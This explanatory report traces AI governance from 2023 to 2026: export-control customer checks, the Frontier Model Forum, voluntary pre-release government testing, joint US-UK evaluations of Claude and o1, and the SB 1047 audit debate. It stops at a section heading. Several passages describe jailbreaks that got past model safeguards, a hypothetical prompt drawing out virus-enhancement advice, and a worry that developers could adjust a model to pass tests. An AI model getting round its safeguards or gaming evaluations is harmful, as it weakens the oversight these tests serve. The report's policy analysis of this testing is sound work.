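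President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, removing the basis for the training-run reports. The proposed rule was still not law that March, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation.

### Customer checks as export control

Know-your-customer duties appeared again in the rules on exporting chips. A week before Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses for exports of advanced chips worldwide. Data center operators could apply for "validated end user" status, which carried baseline security obligations, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). This status resembled Smith's proposed data center license but did not depend on testing the models inside the data center.

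In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* pointed out that no American export control would then restrict renting out computing power, so a firm that could not buy the chips might still use them remotely. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule, and the law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

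Meanwhile, the administration applied many of the same requirements case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). In January 2026, the Federal Register (2026) published conditions for selling certain chips to China, including "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The law firm Baker McKenzie explained that if the buyer rents out computing power, the license applicant must also verify that weights trained on the chips will not go to undisclosed users without the bureau's permission.

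In November 2026 the department closed much of the gap for remote use. Advanced chips now need a license if they are for a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is meant to stop anyone from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A provider must therefore know where its large customers are headquartered, but not whether their models are dangerous, which Smith's licenses were meant to establish.

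### Smith's position in 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and officials then pressed OpenAI to delay one of its own. This gave the government something like the veto Microsoft had proposed, but the government had not published conditions for developers to meet. Stan (2026) reported in *Brad Smith* that Smith thought Washington was right to act on the danger it saw in Anthropic's model but had used the wrong tool. He described the result as "regulation without transparent or complete rules", which left businesses unable to plan.

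In October Smith told the BBC that AI faced fewer safety rules than milk or washing machines. He wanted global rules, with Britain in the lead, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*. He demanded that companies be legally required to write incident reports, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns*. He also demanded an "emergency brake" for developers, which Revell (2026) described in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*. The 2023 plan also included a brake, but for AI that controlled critical infrastructure. Incident reports are a weaker safeguard than a license because they come after something has gone wrong.

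Mills (2026), in *AI Needs Safety Laws Like Washing Machines, Brad Smith*, reports that Smith also called for independent, government-led evaluation of models before release. If that account is right, Smith still wanted government scrutiny before release, though an evaluation that a model need not pass is weaker than a license.

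## The Frontier Model Forum as the industry's own body, 2023 to 2026

On July 26, 2023, the day after Amodei asked the Senate for compulsory tests, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The same four companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House the week before. The Forum needed only the companies' agreement, whereas Altman's proposed licensing agency and Smith's proposed data center licenses would have needed a new law. It is still running more than three years later.

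### Members, money and mandate

In their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the founders said the body would advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with policymakers and others, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. They promised a charter, an executive board, and an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives".

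The Forum's *Our mission* no longer lists the fourth aim. It now gives three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. None of these includes supervising the Forum's members. The Forum concentrates on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

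Chris Meserole, the executive director, leads the Forum under an operating board of representatives from the member companies. The companies' fees fund the Forum. Its mission page does not mention the advisory board that was supposed to bring in other perspectives. The Forum falls under section 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations. Such associations may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it, and its members lobby in their own names.

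Amazon and Meta joined on May 20, 2024, according to the Forum's *Updates* page, bringing the membership to six companies. The membership was still the same in June 2026 and did not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

To join the Forum, according to its *Membership* page, a company must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models carry risks and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing them. It must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations, and commit to at least three years of funding. Its safety reviews must be ones that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release. The conditions set no level of risk at which a company must hold back a model, and a company that has never delayed a release can qualify if its procedures allow for a delay.

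### Grants and guidance

The AI Safety Fund, which dates from late 2023, pays outside researchers to study how to test frontier models and make them safer. It totals a little over $10 million. The four founding companies contributed, as did the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. A second group of 11 grantees received more than $5 million, the Forum said in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* in December 2025.

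The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, at first administered the fund independently. It announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the money directly since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. One purpose of the grants is to make independent evaluation of frontier models possible, but a researcher who wants to develop a test of those models now applies to an organization that the models' developers oversee. The fund has therefore lost a safeguard against favoritism, though the Forum may well award the grants fairly.

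The Forum also publishes guidance. In July 2024 it issued briefs on basic security practices and on early best practices for safety evaluations, and its later technical reports include one on third-party assessments. These papers can help companies run better tests and can give official standards bodies a first draft. The Forum's membership criteria do not require any company to follow the guidance.

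### Warnings between rivals

In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement on sharing information, which the Forum described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model. It also covers "capabilities of concern", which include helping to make weapons, hacking, and operating autonomously.

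Suppose Anthropic finds a prompt that gets Claude to explain how to make a virus more infectious. The same prompt may work on Gemini and ChatGPT. If Anthropic publishes it, attackers will learn it too, but keeping it secret may leave the other two models vulnerable for months. A confidential channel lets Google and OpenAI fix the flaw before attackers learn the prompt.

Competitors need legal protection for exchanges like this because antitrust law limits what they may agree among themselves and details of a flaw can reveal trade secrets. The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and protections with its members' experts and lawyers. The agreement came 20 months after the founders announced that sharing information would be a Forum priority.

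Members have since used the channel to share security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, among other things, according to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It did not say how many warnings members had sent or who had sent them, so outsiders cannot tell whether all six contribute.

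Sharing is voluntary and so far restricted to members, although the Forum plans a trial with other frontier companies. The founders had also promised a channel to governments. The Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) describes voluntary briefings in which a developer might tell an agency about a new capability, with both sides agreeing on what is useful to share. A company could keep an embarrassing discovery from both its rivals and the government without breaking the agreement.

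### What the Forum can do to a member

The Forum has no stated power to inspect its members. Its closest equivalent is the admission process, in which a company that wants to join supplies evidence about itself. The membership criteria do not mention any later review. If the Forum did hire an inspector, the companies being inspected would pay the inspector and oversee the people who made the choice.

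The Forum also has no stated power to publish an adverse finding about a member, and it keeps what members share under the 2025 agreement confidential. The membership criteria include no penalty for a company that stops meeting them and no procedure for expelling it. The Forum's bylaws may include an expulsion procedure, as those of trade associations often do, but representatives of the other members would probably make the decision. A company that left after its three years of funding would lose access to its rivals' warnings and some standing as a responsible developer.

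Meserole has never presented the Forum as a regulator. He told a House subcommittee that he had joined because the world would need "trusted and credible channels" for telling the public and policymakers what frontier models can do (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The companies are well placed to provide this information because they see a new model's abilities before anyone else and employ many of the people who can interpret them. They may also tell one another things in confidence that they would hesitate to tell an agency that could punish them. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said in 2023 that the Forum was well placed to act quickly. Agreeing on sharing information took 20 months, which was not especially quick, though a treaty could easily have taken longer.

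Critics object that members judge themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, wrote in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth". It said the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clarity about who makes decisions. All of these developers except xAI belong to the Forum, either directly or through a parent company. The Forum requires members to publish guidelines, but those guidelines can evidently still have these faults.

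An industry body might also give legislators a reason to put off a law. When the companies founded the Forum, Confino (2023) described it in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". The policy against lobbying partly answers this concern. But in the same testimony in which Meserole said he would not advocate specific measures, he advised policymakers to strengthen existing information channels, including the Forum's, before creating new ones. His reason was that building on established relationships is faster. His advice was about sharing information and did not oppose inspection, but following it would also have kept the Forum central.

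The members' commercial interests can also influence which dangers they emphasize. Meserole warned the subcommittee about "adversarial distillation", in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a better one without permission. The copy can have the original's abilities without its safeguards, which is a security problem, but it can also take customers from the Forum's members.

The American nuclear industry has a body that does inspect its members, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which plant operators founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but other operators' chief executives learn the grades, and a bad one can raise a plant's insurance costs. Operators also answer to the Nuclear Regulatory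 Commission, a federal agency that can fine them or shut a plant down. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so each has an interest in how the others behave. AI companies share some of that interest, but they compete for the same customers, whereas most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies that lost little by helping one another. The Forum does not grade its members, so an insurer or regulator would have no grade to act on.

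### The standards authority planned in 2026

In September 2026, news reports revealed that three of the Forum's founders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were planning another body. They had discussed it privately before Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They modeled the body on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an American-led body of this type on July 14, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

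The three companies first wanted the federal government to oversee the body, and the White House drafted an order to create a public-private regulator. The order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed new rules, according to 李's summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

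By September 24, 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had decided to go ahead with their AI safety group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

SAFA would have a wider role than the Forum. According to 李, it would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. It would also certify auditors. This could make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one, but three of the companies most in need of auditing would design the qualification. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does this, but some in the group doubted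 that CAISI had enough resources. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) suggested that SAFA might also set checkpoints for developers to meet as their models became more powerful.

All this would go well beyond sharing warnings. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the planners had not set out what powers SAFA would have to enforce its standards. FINRA's power comes largely from federal law. Most firms that sell securities to the American public must belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Without a similar law, an AI company that disliked SAFA's standards could decline to join.

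The planners also did not expect SAFA to assess Meta or many open-source developers in its first round, although it might cover them later if their models became capable enough. Because SAFA would decide which models needed assessment, some in the industry feared that it would become a barrier to competitors. One person who had been involved with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up an organization, and doubted that another one would solve the problem. Nick Clegg was among the critics of self-regulation that September. As Meta's president of global affairs in 2024, he had welcomed the company's membership of the Forum.

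In October the White House and several leading companies released a separate voluntary commitment. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, described it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation. The three companies had not announced SAFA's launch by early December, though their timetable runs into 2027.

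## Promises to let governments test models, 2023 to 2025

The companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum also promised to let outsiders test their models. The promise changed several times between July 2023 and August 2024, gradually giving governments a larger role. The first version let a company choose all its own testers. In the last version, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give an American government institute access to major new models before release.

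### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced voluntary commitments at the White House. According to the official fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", carried out partly by independent experts.

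In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised "internal and external red-teaming" for all major public releases of the models covered. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave or show dangerous abilities. The tests would pay particular attention to weapons, hacking, bias and whether a model could copy itself. The companies also promised to draw on "independent domain experts", but each company could pick the experts. The document mentions governments only as parties with which the companies would "work toward information sharing". An Associated Press story published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), pointed out that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

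The commitments covered only models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which at the time included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that lagged behind its rivals could therefore release its best model yet without any commitment to have it tested. A September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), fixed this by comparing a new model with the same company's previous best.

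Both versions were to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered some of those issues. TIME explained that companies would have to report their test results to the government once NIST had written guidelines for testing. This requirement was weaker than letting officials run their own tests, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

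### Sunak's deal and the Bletchley summit

In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street and got each of them to agree to give the government access to models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). But the wording Sunak announced publicly in June was "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Read literally, "or" would let a company offer priority access after a release instead of access before it.

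British officials were still working out what access they had obtained. They did not know whether they would get a model's weights, or whether they could run it on government machines secure enough for classified material. The alternative was a link to a model on the company's own computers. They asked for the weights, but the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments would then want the same. The British dropped the request once they realized they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. Officials privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

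Testing on the companies' computers created another problem, because staff who could watch the tests might adjust a model to pass them. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the British tests or make individual testers identify themselves. The testers would not enter classified information. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that they could ask about a harmless virus instead, since a model that could give detailed advice on that could do the same for a dangerous one.

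The wider agreement came on November 2, 2023, at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI took part, along with the leaders of ten countries and the European Union. China attended the summit but did not take part in this agreement. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants recognized the importance of bringing governments and developers together "to collaborate on testing the next generation" of AI models. They agreed that developers had a responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests. Governments recognized "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", before and after deployment, for models "developed within their countries".

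This text does not oblige any company to give a government a model. The UK government nevertheless presented it as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe. It was described as a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing" in evidence published by the UK Parliament. The phrase about models developed within a country was also awkward for Britain, since most of the companies whose models it wanted to test were American.

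### Who gave Britain access

Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet provided the access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Meta's Nick Clegg said that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

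Clark's difficulty was real because companies often change a model until shortly before release. An early test may cover a different version from the one the public gets, while a late one leaves little time to act on the results. Clegg's reply raised the question of which government was entitled to test at all, and the Bletchley text gave him some support. The companies had welcomed the summit's outcome six months earlier despite both objections.

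The House of Commons science committee asked the government to list the models UK AISI had tested before release, any changes the institute had requested, and any developers that had declined to make them. It also asked the government to name any company that had refused access and give the company's reasons. The responsible department did not answer similar questions from the press, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

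UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, mentions one frontier model tested before deployment. This was probably Google's Gemini Ultra. People with knowledge of the matter told TIME that UK AISI had tested Gemini Ultra before its launch and found no significant new risks. The other early tests TIME identified came later.

Access then improved. Before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, UK AISI tested a near-final version and shared the results with its American counterpart. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred from Anthropic's wording that the access had been shallow. It warned that testers with shallow access might miss dangerous abilities that users, with much more time and better techniques, would later find. By November 2024 UK AISI had evaluated 16 models, though many of its tests were on models that were already public.

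### The Seoul commitments

The next version, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came on May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. It had 16 original signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI, Amazon, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

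The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to set out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and what the company would do if a model reached them. In the extreme, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This commitment is stricter than anything in the White House or Bletchley texts, but each company would set its own thresholds and judge whether a model had crossed them.

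The passages on outside testing are much weaker. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) says companies should consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", and lists their home governments as one possible source. If details are too sensitive to publish, companies should share them with trusted parties, including those governments, again "as appropriate". Companies also promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing their models, which a company could do by explaining that no government took part.

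Under a footnote-like definition, a company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which is the United States for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Britain co-hosted the summit and had the larger testing institute, but it gained no specific claim on their models.

The Seoul text led companies to publish safety policies that people could compare. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), although xAI had missed its deadline for a final policy. In an update before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) said it remained committed to its promises from both Bletchley and Seoul, which suggests that it considered itself bound by even the vaguer Bletchley text.

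### The American agreements

Altman announced in the summer of 2024 that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute "early access to our next foundation model", according to *OpenAI Open to Federal Safety Testing*. On August 29, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute access to the company's "major new models" both "prior to and following their public release", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements.

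This was the clearest wording so far because it identified the tester and promised access both before and after release. But NIST's announcement did not define a "major" model or give a minimum number of days. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) also noted that the memoranda were not legally binding. The institute therefore could not sue for access if a company stopped granting it.

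### What the joint tests involved

The first joint American and British test covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, 2024. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published a report four weeks after it. They had access to the model for "a limited period" and did not publish how long it lasted.

For comparison, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI later called at least 20 business days appropriate for most serious risks, as quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. In their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) acknowledged that they could reach firmer conclusions with more time and resources. They expected real users to find methods they had missed for improving the model's performance and getting around its safeguards.

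The published methods relied on the model's inputs and outputs. In many tests, the model acted as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task, ran the command it proposed in an isolated computer environment, returned the result and repeated the cycle. The testers also asked multiple-choice questions about biology and tried to defeat the model's safeguards. Such tests can show what a model is able to do, but they reveal little about how its developer trained it or decides what to release.

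The results in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* were mixed. Claude solved 32.5% of the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the best comparison model, but it did better than that model at improving other AI programs. With software tools, it exceeded human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings.

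The safeguards performed worst. In most cases, publicly available jailbreaks defeated the version of the safeguards that the American testers tried, and the British testers found that users could routinely get around the safeguards. Anthropic released the model anyway, which broke no promise. The institutes stressed that other companies' models had similar weaknesses, and warned against treating the results as a judgment on whether the model was safe enough to release.

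The second joint test covered OpenAI's o1, released on December 5, 2024. The American institute had help from specialists at the National Security Agency and other federal bodies. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45% of the American institute's hacking challenges, including three in cryptography that no comparison model had solved. The institutes published their findings 13 days after the release. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its safety report on o1 but left out the results.

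This time the institutes did not test safeguards. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), they had an early version of o1 that did not have all the protections OpenAI planned for the public version and had trouble using tools. The testers built workarounds but could not say how a better-tuned version would perform. The published accounts also differ on o1's success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks in UK AISI's tests. It is 46% in the full report, equal to the best comparison model, but 36% in the overview.

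UK AISI did not usually publish even this much. Until late 2025, it shared its results mainly within government and with the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. But the public usually could not find out whether a company had fixed the problems the testers found.

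### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on March 25, 2025, as an "experimental" model. About three weeks later, it published a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google said the card was delayed because the model was experimental.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises in an open letter organized by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to disclose which governments and outside testers had examined each model and when. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

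The parliamentarians' view of deployment was sensible, because calling a model experimental does not make it less dangerous and a safety report is most useful when people start using the model. But the wording of the Seoul commitments weakened their case. The signatories promised public transparency without a deadline and agreed to take account of outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Google could therefore have argued that it had kept its word even if no government had tested Gemini before March 25. The 2023 White House commitments were firmer about publication, because they required a report for every significant public release they covered, but they did not set a deadline either.

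### New names and a new purpose

Both institutes changed their names in 2025, and their work moved further toward national security. When Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The White House commitments had included bias and discrimination among the risks, and the Bletchley participants had also wanted tests for societal harms. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, a minister praised American companies for taking security risks seriously and promised that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

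The American institute became CAISI in June. Commerce Secretary Lutnick complained at the time that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Even so, the center's new tasks included assessing the AI systems of foreign adversaries. In July CAISI worked with OpenAI to look for security flaws that would let an attacker turn ChatGPT Agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer, against its users. OpenAI called this a new kind of collaboration. The 2024 tests had mainly measured whether a model could help someone cause harm.

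Such work gives companies a better reason to cooperate, because they get free expert help with flaws that could drive customers away. The UK government likewise described its institute as helping companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used. But companies have less to gain from tests that might show they should delay a product, and neither institute got the power to require them.

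Britain came closest to making these tests compulsory. In January 2025 the government promised to consult on binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). When a member of Parliament asked that October about requiring tests before deployment, the minister replied that the AI Security Institute worked "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" and had tested more than 30 models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

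### What no company promised

None of these texts gave a government the right to delay a release. The Seoul commitments could require a company to hold back a model, but only on the company's own assessment. Irving told TIME that UK AISI could identify dangers but could not certify a model as safe, because the science of evaluation was too weak to rule out every risk. That is a good reason not to treat a passed test as a license, but a weaker reason not to let testers stop a release when they have found something serious.

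The companies did not promise access to weights either. Their fear of theft was reasonable, and Britain did not yet have the expertise or equipment to study weights properly. Irving said the institute would ask again if it needed weights. He also acknowledged that, with the existing level of access, some experiments could be done only inside the companies.

The Seoul signatories also did not offer to let officials observe training, although they said they would assess risks before and during it "as appropriate". METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that companies should disclose how they decide whether to train larger models and how they limit the risks of internal use. A government that first sees a model shortly before its release may be months too late to influence the decision to train it or the limits on its internal use.

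The joint tests of Claude and o1 came closest to an international inspectorate. They involved two allied governments, whose institutes each ran their own tests. The governments at Bletchley planned to share results with other countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". No company offered access to its models to a body answerable to many states, although OpenAI had proposed such a body in May 2023.

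## The dispute over mandatory third-party audits, 2024 to 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI took part voluntarily in the joint American and British tests of 2024. Legislators in California and New York wanted mandatory outside checks, so they wrote bills requiring annual audits by independent firms. The laws both states eventually passed do not require audits. In 2026, Illinois passed a law that requires them, with support from OpenAI, which had opposed California's bill two years earlier.

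### Anthropic's case for outside testing

Anthropic argued for compulsory outside checks before any of these bills existed. Its *Charting a path to AI accountability* asked governments to require external red-teaming before advanced AI systems are released. The company also wanted auditors who understood machine learning, could protect valuable secrets and would work quickly.

Anthropic made its fullest case for third-party testing in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy*, published in March 2024. By then the company had a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it tests its own models for dangerous abilities and promises to release only those that pass. Anthropic called this kind of testing insufficient because it relies on the decisions of a single private company. It expected that the law would eventually require some form of third-party testing for AI models to be released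 widely.

Anthropic proposed testing in two stages. A fast automated test would cover a wide range of dangers and err toward false alarms. If it found a possible problem, human experts would examine the model more thoroughly. Private firms might run some of the legally required tests, while government agencies would test for national security risks.

Anthropic wanted only a small set of compulsory tests, because regulations are hard to remove once passed. It also thought that tests that are easy to run might fail to measure safety, while accurate ones might cost so much that only large companies could afford them. It therefore wanted companies to do practice runs first, and it gave no date for a law. This was more cautious than Amodei's request to the Senate eight months earlier for mandatory tests by 2025 or 2026.

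### What SB 1047 would have required

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024 to cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed adding third-party audits from 2028. The final bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), moved the start date up to January 1, 2026.

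Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An auditor would have checked every year whether the developer was complying with these requirements.

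The developer would have hired the auditor, but a state agency would have written the rules for audits. The auditor would have had access to unredacted documents, reported any violations, and assessed the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety had real authority. The developer would have had to publish the audit report. It could have redacted trade secrets and material that endangered public safety, but the state's attorney general could have demanded the full version.

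The auditor could not have stopped a release. Audits would have been annual, so a company could have launched several models between audits, and it would not have had to follow the auditor's recommendations. The attorney general could have sued over violations, with the largest fines reserved for those that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. These fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million. A company that skipped an audit without causing harm would mainly have risked a court order.

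### The letters of July and August 2024

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill only with substantial amendments. It mainly objected to what it called "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state punish a company for an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic wanted companies to publish safety plans but choose the contents themselves. The state could then act if a company failed to follow its plan, lied about it or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe occurred, a company whose poor plan had contributed to it would share liability.

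Anthropic also asked legislators to:

- abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state body that would have issued safety guidance;
- remove the duty of cloud providers to check customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model;
- give companies 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours;
- narrow the protections for whistleblowers.

It did not mention audits. The legislators abolished the division and made the quality of a company's safety plan relevant to its liability, but kept the customer checks and the 72-hour deadline.

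On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. This time it did discuss the audits, which it accepted, but it was concerned about how the state might direct the auditors. The bill would let a state agency issue binding requirements for auditors, who would also have to judge whether a company had taken "reasonable care", a vague term. Anthropic feared that bad rules would distract auditors from the core safety questions, but thought good ones could produce clear standards and a competent auditing profession. It also named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable while the technology changed.

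On the same day, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing SB 1047. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the worst risks, such as biological weapons, concern national security. He warned that "a patchwork of state laws" would be worse for innovation and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

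Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was a slight exaggeration, since Kwon had objected to giving state agencies enforcement powers. But Kwon did not mention audits, which Altman had recommended to the Senate in May 2023. Kwon also did not mention that the bill required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, one of the federal bodies whose expertise he praised, or that the bill would not apply where federal law preempted it.

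The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta also sent lawmakers long letters. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of placing unrealistic obligations on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) were similarly concerned that standards and tests were immature. But xAI's Elon Musk said California should probably pass the bill.

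Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, for reasons that had little to do with audits. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

### How California and New York dropped their audits

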